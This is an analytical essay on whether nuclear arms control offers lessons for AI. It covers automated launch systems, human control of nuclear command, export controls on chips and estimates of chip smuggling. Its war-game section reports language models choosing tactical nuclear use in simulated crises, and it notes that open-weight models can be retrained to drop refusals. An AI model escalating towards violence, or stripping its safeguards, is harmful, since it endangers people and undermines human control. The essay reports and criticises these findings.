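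The Soviet Union is hard to reconcile with Singer's argument. It built Perimetr, a semi-automated system that could, once switched on and under certain conditions, enable a nuclear launch without further action by the leadership. Austin Long of MIT explains in a paper included in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that the system appealed to Soviet leaders because they had no clear line of succession and did not trust their generals, so they could not count on anyone to retaliate if they died. A modern dictator in the same position might be tempted by an AI that imitated the dictator's own decisions. That dictator would be choosing between a machine and a general who might be disloyal, which is not the choice Singer describes.

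*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that automating a nuclear threat can make it more credible because people have less control over it. A weak government might want that advantage. Singer is probably right about most nuclear powers, but one exception among the nine would be enough to create the danger.

### War games between language models

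In the experiment for which *AI Arms and Influence* is better known, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast what its opponent would do, and then chose an action. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 16 games, at least one side threatened to use strategic weapons, which can destroy cities.

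The 95 per cent figure is the share of games in which any player used a tactical nuclear weapon at least once. It does not mean that the models chose nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time, although the New York Post called them "bloodthirsty". In a 15-turn game, an 18 per cent chance of nuclear use at each turn would be enough to produce the figure.

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) object, more basically, that war games are meant to study how people reason and argue under pressure, and a game between language models provides data only about language models. They note that Payne accepts this distinction and is more careful than the headlines.

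Panda and Reddie also suggest a plausible reason why the models escalate, though nobody can say exactly why a model makes a particular choice. Published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and much less about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on the enemy believing them. Officials tend to express their doubts in private, so those doubts rarely get into the text models learn from.

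Their criticism of the games as evidence about human behaviour is convincing. But if officers start asking models for advice in a crisis, the models' own tendencies will matter, and Payne's results suggest that developers should test for a bias towards escalation. The results do not show how often leaders would ask for such advice or follow it, and developers have since replaced the models Payne used.

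### How AI could lead people into war

Singer thinks AI is making nuclear war more likely, even though people will make the decision to attack. The essay describes three ways this could happen: arms racing, miscalculation and shorter decision times.

Singer thinks leaders are especially afraid of losing the AI arms race. In other arms races, a country that was behind could still threaten or deter its rival. Germany launched 17 large warships to Britain's 29 between 1908 and 1912, yet the German navy remained a threat throughout the First World War. China deters the United States with about 16 per cent as many warheads. But many leaders believe that second place in AI would be worthless and perhaps permanent, so they treat each advance by a rival as an emergency. This belief can make war more likely even if it is wrong.

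Governments could miscalculate because they are deceived. Singer writes that AI-generated fakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. Governments could also miscalculate out of ignorance, because they can count an enemy's missiles but have no good way to measure how well its AI would perform in battle. Before 1914, European leaders wrongly thought that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker, and this belief hurried them into war. Singer sees a similar belief today that AI favours whoever strikes first.

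The argument about decision time concerns hypersonic glide weapons, which can manoeuvre around sensors and defences. Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning of attack and choose a response. According to Singer, the new weapons could reduce that to less than ten minutes, because they get much closer before anyone detects them. This argument is the weakest part of the case against AI, because hypersonic weapons depend at least as much on rocketry and aerodynamics as on AI, and infrared satellites can still detect the launch.

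AI can shorten decisions by producing assessments and attack plans faster, which puts pressure on commanders to keep up. The Federation of American Scientists held a roundtable on AI and nuclear risk in February 2026 with more than 60 participants, and speed was their most consistent worry. One panellist pointed out that delay can calm a crisis, because human diplomacy is slow and gives both sides time to show restraint.

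### Keeping launch in authorised hands

Nuclear powers have long faced the related problem of making sure their weapons work whenever the leader gives the order, but never without it. The United States relies partly on the two-person rule, which forbids anyone to handle a nuclear weapon or carry out a launch alone. In a missile bunker, two officers must check the order and turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

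Many nuclear weapons also have a coded lock called a permissive action link. Nobody can arm the weapon without the right code, and later versions disable the weapon after several wrong attempts. The locks protect against thieves as well as disobedient officers. President Kennedy ordered them in 1962 for American weapons in Europe, where allied forces had access to some of the weapons.

Such a lock works only if people use it properly. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that the Air Force for years kept the launch code of its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros so that entering it would not delay a launch. The Air Force denies this.

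These practices control how people carry out an order but do not test whether the order is wise. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement. The main protections against a mistaken order are time to think and a second source of information, as an incident in the Soviet Union showed.

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning centre, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he knew that the satellite system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflected off high clouds had set off the satellites' sensors, which were designed to detect the heat of missiles.

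Petrov did not have the authority to launch anything, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning. But he could doubt it because some of what he knew did not come from the satellites.

### Limits on AI in nuclear command

Governments have begun to set similar limits on AI. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement has no means of verification. A month later the United States adopted Section 1638 of its defence act for 2025, which makes it US policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's order to use nuclear weapons.

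Singer thinks the two presidents agreed easily because neither would ever have considered the alternative. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of Project Maven, is more positive. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), he calls the agreement an important starting point that still needs practical measures to support it.

The promises allow many uses of AI in nuclear forces. In March 2026 the commander of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear arsenal, told Congress that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission because it helps analyse large amounts of data. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes this as evidence of a rush to integrate AI.

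The Federation of American Scientists' roundtable did not treat all such uses alike. Its discussion and Long's paper together suggest roughly this order, from least to most risky:

| Use of AI | Risk | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance and logistics | Low | The work resembles civilian uses of AI |
| Weapons research | Low | It mostly benefits states that already have test data |
| Keeping communications working | Fairly low | AI could find new routes for orders after an attack |
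| Planning targets and bomber routes | Fairly low | Planners already use similar tools, but quicker plans could rush a leader |
| Early warning | Disputed | AI could improve the analysis or add false alarms |
| Advising the president | High | Nobody knows much about how advanced AI affects a leader's judgement |
| Reassigning weapons to targets during a war | High | AI would be redesigning an attack as it happened |
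| Deciding to launch without a person | Extreme | Nobody could correct a mistake in time |

Unlike some participants, Long expects AI in early warning to add only modestly to the risk of a false alarm, because computers already do much of that work. Participants were more worried about AI that combines data from different sensors.

A system can also move down the table gradually. American presidents already have a reference binder for nuclear decisions. Long imagines putting the same pages on a tablet, then adding links to databases, then having the software predict what the president wants to know, and finally having it recommend an option. Each step is small and might seem reasonable, but the result is an AI adviser. The Federation of American Scientists therefore suggests new testing and approval before any support tool is used for a more sensitive job.

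### What a human decision is worth

Requiring people to make attack decisions is of limited use if they see only what an AI system shows them. Shanahan thinks the greatest danger may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true" rather than from giving it authority over weapons. People already tend to trust a machine's output too much (automation bias), and Shanahan expects frontier models to make this worse.

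The danger is greatest when AI removes an independent second source of information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a real nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million, and that a warning system never misses a real attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. When the system reports an attack, there is only about a 1 per cent chance that the attack is real. If a second, independent system with the same error rate also reports one, the chance rises to about 99 per cent. But if a single AI processes the data from both systems and makes the same mistake with each, the second report adds nothing and the chance is still about 1 per cent, even though the screen could look identical in both cases.

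The reviewers of the Minab target seem to have been in a worse position than Petrov. Albergotti points out that reviewers who had outdated information and no older satellite images for comparison had little reason to doubt that the site was military. The information that could have changed their minds was on the internet and in another analyst's note. Requiring another person to approve the strike would not have helped if that person had seen the same record.

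Human control therefore depends on practical conditions such as access to information from outside the system, enough time to use it, and permission to say no. Armies can test for these conditions. The Federation of American Scientists recommends testing people and AI together under realistic conditions, including false alarms and attempts to manipulate the system. An army could do something similar with Maven by adding known schools and hospitals to practice target lists and counting how many its reviewers reject.

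## How far AI resembles nuclear weapons

Some nuclear practices carry over to AI easily, such as giving people time and a second source of information before an attack. Others depended on properties of uranium, warheads or Cold War governments that may have no equivalent in AI.

According to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), analysts have compared AI to more than fifty things, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials, but nuclear weapons have become the favourite comparison. People use it to argue both for building AI faster and for accepting restraint. In February 2025 Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", while Sam Altman of OpenAI has proposed an international agency on the scale of the IAEA.

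### Eight features compared

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| Civilian value | Reactors supply less than a tenth of the world's energy | Useful in most kinds of work |
| Scarce inputs | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips, though better methods can reduce the number needed |
| Copying | Each weapon needs its own material and parts | Anyone who has the weights can copy a model exactly |
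| Visibility | Tests and missile launches leave traces that other countries can detect | Outsiders can see a data centre but not what it computes |
| Agreement about the danger | Broad since Hiroshima | Experts and governments disagree |
| Speed of change | Years or decades | Months |
| Effect of possession | Even a few crude weapons transform a country's position | Mostly depends on how good the AI is |

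Nuclear weapons and AI differ in who develops them, and this affects almost every proposal for control. The American government ran the Manhattan Project and could order its scientists to keep secrets or stop work. According to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. Spending differs too. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable compared the Manhattan Project's cost, less than $50 billion after inflation, with more than $400 billion of current investment in AI data centres.

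Gibbons sees one similarity in how few people make the decisions. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. But a launch does its damage within the hour, while a released model does harm only when other people misuse it. Gibbons quotes two experts who argue in the magazine Foreign Affairs that releasing such a broadly useful technology to the public has no nuclear equivalent. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) add in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that the leading AI companies can change global security faster than governments can design rules. A government that signed an AI treaty would therefore need domestic laws to make its companies comply. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, an episode of a podcast on nuclear weapons, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing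 AI at home is the harder and more urgent job.

AI progress is also harder to detect than nuclear progress. After the bombing of Hiroshima, the whole world knew that atomic weapons existed. Governments still had trouble tracking later developments, as Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment recounts in an essay for the Federation of American Scientists. American aircraft picked up radioactive particles from the first Soviet test in August 1949, but analysts disagreed about whether a bomb had produced them, and President Truman seems to have remained doubtful for years. An AI breakthrough releases no such particles, so a company could train a far better model and use it privately for months before any outsider learned of it.

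Hiroshima and Nagasaki also gave governments a shared idea of the danger. AI has caused no comparable disaster, and Panda thinks it may never have a "Hiroshima moment", because it may spread gradually through armies and economies as electricity did. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, suggests that nuclear winter is a better comparison than nuclear war. Nuclear winter is the global cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, and its effects would spread through farming and trade in ways that are hard to predict.

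Shared alarm about nuclear weapons did not quickly produce controls. The Baruch Plan had failed within two years of Hiroshima, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) did not open for signature until 1968. The lack of consensus about AI is therefore a real obstacle, but even if a disaster created consensus, a treaty might not follow for decades.

The NPT took twenty months from opening for signature to entering into force, and AI could change a great deal in that time. If the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, as the AI Security Institute estimated in February, it would grow nearly twentyfold in twenty months. If a treaty defined dangerous models by what models could do when negotiators wrote it, the definition would be out of date before the treaty took effect.

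### Horowitz and Kahn's case against the nuclear framework

The best-argued case against borrowing from nuclear policy is by Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. Michael Horowitz directs Perry World House, and Lauren Kahn is an analyst at Georgetown University. They describe the nonproliferation system as essentially an export cartel: a few countries control something that others cannot get without them, and supply it for energy but not for weapons. They argue that this can't work for AI because:

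- AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy.
- AI has no excludable input, meaning one that suppliers can withhold as they withhold enriched uranium and plutonium.
- The strategic value of AI is continuous. It rises with performance, whereas a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't.

Events since June 2025 have affected these arguments differently.

### General-purpose technology

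Horowitz and Kahn write that AI is "not a weapon at all". They accept that it might help unskilled people make weapons of mass destruction, but say nobody knows whether that risk is real or hypothetical. Either way, they argue, AI is only one of several things that make such weapons easier to get. Having more physicists with doctorates is another, and governments do not regulate advanced degrees as they regulate weapons.

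Klyman and Piliero argue that civilian and military uses are easier to separate in nuclear technology than in AI. A country can run a power station on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so the United States can supply nuclear technology on condition that the buyer does neither. But an AI system that helps chemists find drugs, they say, can also help a terrorist find poisons. The nuclear distinction is less firm than they suggest, since a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can go on to enrich it for bombs, although inspectors can at least measure the enrichment.

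The claim that AI is general-purpose has held up well, as Anthropic's trouble with overly broad biology blocks illustrates, but the inference that a general-purpose technology is a poor target for controls has not. GPT-6.2 Astra can write business software and can also take over a simulated company network, and OpenAI restricted the second ability without withdrawing the model. Anthropic did much the same with Fable's biology abilities. These restrictions resemble the nuclear practice of supplying fuel while withholding enrichment plants much more than a ban on AI. They work only while the company keeps the model's weights to itself.

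The comparison with doctorates also looks weaker now, because a physicist takes many years to train while a model can be copied in minutes. A physicist can refuse to help, but someone who has a model's weights can often retrain it not to refuse.

### Inputs that can be withheld

Computing power is the closest thing AI has to fissile material, and Horowitz and Kahn concede that its supply is highly concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But Horowitz and Kahn expect the concentration to be temporary, and they cite reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. Developers can also get more from each chip by improving their methods. Export controls therefore delay the spread of advanced AI, and governments have to decide how to use that time.

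Horowitz and Kahn contrast this with nuclear technology, which they say depends on finite, geographically concentrated raw materials. But uranium is fairly common in the earth's crust. Bomb-grade uranium is scarce because enrichment is difficult and expensive, and advanced chips are scarce for a similar reason. On this point, AI looks more like nuclear technology than they allow.

The larger difference is that each bomb uses up kilograms of uranium or plutonium, while a chip can train one model after another and users can copy each model without limit. A limit on fissile material therefore also limits the number of bombs. Panda adds that physics largely determines how much fissile material is worth worrying about. The IAEA can therefore use a figure such as 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium for decades. No equivalent figure exists for compute, because better algorithms can make training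 more efficient, and data and training methods also affect how dangerous a model is.

Evidence from 2026 mostly supports Horowitz and Kahn here. The AI Security Institute estimates that the best open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking ability by only a few months, whereas the Soviet Union took four years to match the first American bomb, even with spies. But even a short lead can help defenders who use it well, which was the idea behind Project Glasswing.

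### Value by degrees or all at once

Horowitz and Kahn group AI with machine guns, aircraft carriers and electricity rather than with nuclear weapons. They call nuclear weapons binary because even the oldest and crudest one has enormous political importance, which those other technologies never had merely by existing. A single American bomber destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945, whereas more than 300 had set fire to Tokyo on the night of 9 March, killing more than 100,000 people. Horowitz and Kahn cite the 2025 American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as evidence of how much other countries will do to stop a state from getting its first nuclear weapon.

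The jumps in ability during 2026 seem to contradict this. On the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, OpenAI's models went from never succeeding to succeeding in every completed run. To anyone defending a similar network, that looks like a change from safe to unsafe.

A jump of this kind can come from fairly smooth improvement. The institute's easier test takes 32 steps. If a model has a 90 per cent chance of completing each step and cannot recover from a failure, it will finish about 3 per cent of the time. If the chance at each step rises to 99 per cent, it will finish about 72 per cent of the time. An observer who looked only at completed attacks would see a large jump in ability, although the model's success rate at each step had risen by only a tenth.

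AI can cross thresholds that matter to defenders, but these differ from the nuclear threshold. Each kind of task has its own, and a model that has passed the one for hacking may be far from the one for designing a new biological weapon. The lead gained by crossing one has also been short, only weeks in the case of Claude Mythos Preview. And defenders can raise the threshold by repairing their systems, so an attacking model becomes less effective as it ages, whereas a nuclear bomb from 1945 would still destroy a city.

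The argument that AI's value is continuous therefore still holds for national power in 2026, but it applies poorly to misuse. A criminal needs only a model good enough for the job. Once an open-weight model reaches that level, the existence of a better one makes little difference to the victim. Companies have already moved closer to the nuclear approach by setting thresholds for particular dangers, such as OpenAI's "Critical" rating for hacking, and adding restrictions as a model approaches them.

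Horowitz and Kahn also make an exception for superintelligence. They consider the idea ambiguous and unproven, but accept that it could give its creator a lasting advantage and so make possession of AI binary, with a state either having it or not. Whether or not such a threshold exists, governments that expect one may act as if it does.

### What they would use instead

Horowitz and Kahn recommend working through existing bodies that set standards and coordinate safe use, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. They fear that pursuing an "IAEA for AI" would draw effort away from these more practical measures.

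Aviation standards are a better model for preventing AI accidents than for preventing misuse. Airlines and governments follow them largely because nobody profits from a crash. Ransomware gangs profit from break-ins, so a standard for responsible use will not persuade them to stop. Standards could still bind the companies that supply the models. The FDA, for example, keeps a new drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective, a stricter rule than many of the nuclear-inspired proposals for AI.

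Klyman and Piliero look for precedents among agreements that restrict behaviour but not technology. A 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, for instance, set rules for how their warships should operate near one another but did not limit the ships themselves. Such rules go out of date slowly, because a dangerous manoeuvre remains dangerous when the ships improve. They are more useful against misuse by governments than by criminals, because criminals do not sign agreements.

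### Hatz's review of 43 works

The political scientist Sophia Hatz thinks critics have misunderstood what the comparison is for. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that use nuclear history or theory to draw lessons for AI, and sorted them into four problem areas:

- Early development: how scientists and governments handled a powerful technology when it was new. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, notes that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, and concludes that AI developers should not count on secrecy to give them time for safety work at the end.
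- International security and strategy: rivalry, arms races and deterrence. Jeffrey Ding studied when the United States shared nuclear safety technology with Russia and China. Complex technologies required more trust, because each side had to reveal more about its own systems.
- International institutions and agreements: treaties, inspections and the much-debated idea of an IAEA for AI.
- Domestic safety regulation: lessons from nuclear power stations. One proposal would make developers show that certain risks stay below a limit set in advance.

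Works in the last group compare AI with reactors instead of bombs, so most of Horowitz and Kahn's objections do not apply to them. Regulating reactors does not depend on keeping them scarce.

The literature has also shifted its focus to later periods of nuclear history. Many earlier studies looked at the years between the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938 and the first attempts at international control in the 1940s, when people were trying to prepare for a weapon that did not yet exist or had only just appeared. More recent studies tend to draw on the IAEA, the NPT and later arms treaties. Hatz attributes the change to the rapid development of AI and warns that the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can publish. The pattern is only approximate, since writers on military AI were already drawing on arms control in the 2010s.

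Hatz's main finding is that writers use the comparison in ways that do not require AI to closely resemble nuclear weapons. They borrow concepts from it. One team combined the theory of nuclear arms races with the theory of patent races, and found that spending on safety can increase the danger if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner. Writers also use the comparison to identify what fails. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, so a country behind in AI will probably reject any plan that makes the leader's advantage permanent. Finally, they use it to widen the range of options people will consider. The Acheson–Lilienthal proposal for international ownership of nuclear facilities, for instance, makes it easier to discuss something similar for computing power.

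The review was to some extent bound to find the comparison useful, because it included only works that drew on the nuclear case to give advice about AI. It left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with nuclear history or theory. Nuclear history is also a single case, so we cannot test how many countries would have built the bomb without the NPT.

Still, Hatz and the critics disagree less than their titles suggest. Many of the scholars in the review reject copying the IAEA, and several critics borrow from nuclear policy themselves. Panda (2026), one of these critics, argues in *Trust, but P(verify)* that people who want to verify limits on AI can learn from the long and difficult history of doing so for nuclear weapons. The comparison does more harm when people treat it as a plan, and careful scholarship about the Baruch Plan would not correct that. In 2024, a commission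 that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for advanced AI.

### A test for borrowing nuclear practices

A practical way to settle these arguments is to ask which feature of nuclear weapons or the Cold War made each nuclear practice work, and then check whether AI shares that feature.

The coded locks on nuclear weapons are a useful precedent for AI models that run on their developers' servers, but not for open-weight models, which users can download. Jason Matheny, a former White House official quoted by Klyman and Piliero, has called for an AI equivalent of these locks, a safety technology that a country would want its rivals to use too. The locks work because a warhead is a single object that a thief can't duplicate, and because tampering can disable it. A hosted model is protected in a similar way because users can reach it only through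 the company, which can refuse them. With an open-weight model, a user can make a copy and then try to remove its safeguards as many times as necessary.

How far AI resembles nuclear weapons can also depend on who might misuse it. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that some arms control agreements rested on parity and mutual vulnerability. Neither superpower could escape destruction, so both had a reason to accept limits. Two governments with equally capable AI might be in that position. A government that expected to keep its lead permanently would not be, and neither would a terrorist group, which has no arsenal to trade away.

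This test is hard to apply because historians disagree about why nuclear practices worked. If inspections and export controls kept the number of nuclear-armed states low, the features to look for in AI are scarce inputs and visible facilities. If Robichaud is right that most governments decided they were better off without the bomb, the important feature was a lack of demand. Almost every government wants advanced AI, so an AI treaty modelled on the NPT would lack that advantage.

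## Restricting materials and knowledge: uranium, chips and model weights

Most governments want advanced AI, so slowing its spread requires restricting the supply. Nuclear exporters have done this for half a century, with much more success at controlling bomb material than information about bombs. In AI, advanced chips correspond to the material and model weights to the information, and weights are even harder to contain than bomb designs were.

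### Significant quantities

The IAEA calls 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, a "significant quantity". It defines this as the approximate amount "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded" (quoted in Moore 2025, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*). The figures allow for material lost in processing, so they are not the minimum for a bomb. For uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, the figure rises to 75 kilograms of uranium-235, and for natural uranium it is 10 tonnes of the metal, because it would still need enriching.

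These numbers matter mainly because they determine how often inspectors visit. Inspectors aim to come often enough that nobody can divert a significant quantity between visits. If a plant's operator could siphon off a kilogram of plutonium a month without the accounts showing it, diverting 8 kilograms would take eight months, so inspectors would have to come at least every eight months. With the US Department of Energy's figure of 4 kilograms, they would have to come at least every four months.

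Some critics think even 4 kilograms is too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an earlier proposal to divide the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by about eight, to roughly 1 kilogram and 3 kilograms. If the critics are right, a government could take enough for a bomb while still undergoing every inspection. Moore points out that the IAEA is chronically short of money, so any debate about changing the figures also involves its budget.

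Rules for protecting material from theft set lower thresholds. In the United States, the strictest category of protection begins at 2 kilograms of plutonium or 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safeguard Categories of SNM*. The lower thresholds are sensible because a thief could combine several small hauls.

### Export rules and the Soviet stocks

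In 1974 the main nuclear exporters published a "trigger list" of equipment and materials that they would sell only under IAEA safeguards. After India's nuclear test that year, they formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, at first known as the London Club, to agree on guidelines for sensitive exports. The guidelines are voluntary, but governments wrote them into their own laws, as Robichaud recounts in Asterisk.

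A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, ran the best-known network for evading these rules. He had taken centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and he later sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. He used workshops and middlemen in several countries so that few individual orders looked alarming. In October 2003 American and British intelligence arranged the interception of a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and Libya gave up its programme two months later. It had been buying for years by then but still had no bomb material. The controls had failed to stop much of this trade, but they had slowed Libya down enough for it to be caught.

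The collapse of the Soviet Union created a different problem, because hundreds of tonnes of the material already lay in a country that often could not pay its guards and scientists. In 1992 an engineer at a plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, took home about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, a little at a time, and stayed within the losses the plant's accounts allowed for. Police found the uranium by chance when they arrested the engineer with acquaintances who had stolen batteries.

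The United States, through Nunn–Lugar and related programmes, paid for fences, radiation detectors and proper inventories at such sites. In 1994 it bought about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a poorly protected plant in Kazakhstan and flew it to Tennessee. Between 1993 and 2013 Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and sold it as fuel for American power stations.

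Measures like these probably did more than deterrence to keep the bomb from terrorists. A threat of retaliation needs a target, but a group like al-Qaeda had no cities to lose, and many of its members expected to die. Al-Qaeda also wanted a bomb and had a sketch of one. Aum Shinrikyo looked into buying a warhead in Russia and prospected for uranium on a sheep station in Western Australia. Both groups failed to get a bomb because they could not obtain the nuclear material.

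Deterrence played an indirect part, because a government thinking of giving a bomb to terrorists had to consider that investigators might trace the material back to it. But the threat of nuclear retaliation does not stop theft by individuals, such as an unpaid engineer who steals uranium. The evidence is also limited, because very few groups ever tried to get a bomb, and nobody knows how many would have tried if material had been easy to buy.

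### The chip supply chain and export licences

More than a dozen countries have learned to enrich uranium, but one company, TSMC, still makes most of the advanced chips for AI. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei, the main Chinese maker, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, its share could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028. The concentration has lasted so far, though Horowitz and Kahn expect it to be temporary.

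The United States began requiring licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to supply the foreign branches of Chinese companies, a requirement the government restated in May 2026, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains.

The United States has both tightened and loosened its controls on chip exports. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with them. The US government restricted the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July, and China then restricted imports of it. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues export licences, stopped presuming that it would refuse exports of the stronger H200 and began to consider them case by case (BIS, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing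 Commodities*, 2026). The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that this change could allow exports of up to a million chips.

These rules are American, and chips have no close equivalent of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The nearest is the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which governments coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use technology. Its members decide by consensus, and *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that Russia has been accused of blocking updates to the control lists. The United States instead claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology, which works as long as Taiwan, the Netherlands and a few others cooperate.

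### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally get around the export rules by renting Nvidia chips in a data centre in Malaysia, for example. It could send its training program and receive the finished weights over the internet, so the chips never entered China. This has no nuclear equivalent, because a government that wants a bomb must physically possess the plutonium.

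BIS closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know that it will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between sites, because networked data centres that work as a unit count as one. The rule also covers a data centre that starts serving Chinese customers after buying the chips.

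Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the government considers likely smuggling routes. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, the rule exempts American companies operating in those countries if the exporter files reports, and it also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

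Much depends on the word "know", because a supplier that sells to a data centre in Brazil may have no idea who will rent the machines next year, and a Chinese customer can rent through a company registered elsewhere. Chip smugglers have used the same weakness for years.

### What the evidence on smuggling shows

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The H100 is a 2022 chip that researchers use as a common unit of computing power. The central estimate is about a third of all AI computing power in China.

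Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so the researchers approached the number from both ends of the trade:

- Diversion: indictments and press investigations describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that went missing outside China or headed there illegally. The researchers discounted these for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled them up on the assumption that the public learns of perhaps a quarter of the trade. That gave about 530,000.
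- Resale: reporters had found dozens of dealers in China, some selling a few chips and others thousands. Multiplying the likely number of dealers by their likely sales gave about 700,000.

The two results are reassuringly close, but both rest partly on the same press reports. The share of smuggling that is discovered is also little more than a guess. Epoch AI puts it anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent, and bases its middle value partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

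The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington research group, found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Reselling the chips is not a crime in China. In customs data for 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

The largest smuggling cases involve companies rather than individual couriers. American prosecutors have accused staff of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment through a front company, although the indictment traces only $510 million of it to China. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's checks found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. On 8 December 2026 prosecutors charged three people with smuggling servers to China on behalf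 of Megaspeed and its customers. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that this seems to be the first time American law enforcement has formally linked the company to smuggling. None of these charges has yet led to a verdict. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, told the Senate that Nvidia finds diversion hard to control because the leak is probably at its "customer's customer's customer".

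A nuclear inspector would regard 50,000 unexplained items as a catastrophe. The same number of unexplained chips is less serious, because a few hundred chips are not enough to give a country a frontier model, while 25 kilograms of uranium can be enough for a bomb. Chip controls can therefore work despite a lot of leakage, though perhaps not a third of the total.

Legal sales could also matter more than smuggling. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so a million H200s would provide more computing power than the middle estimate for all chips smuggled through the end of 2025.

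### How many chips a training run takes

Developers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations in it. Take a run of 10^26 operations on chips that each deliver 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. That is about 40 per cent of an H100's top speed, a realistic figure because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The calculation is:

- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds.
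- 100 days is 8.64 × 10^6 seconds.
- (2.5 × 10^11) ÷ (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips.

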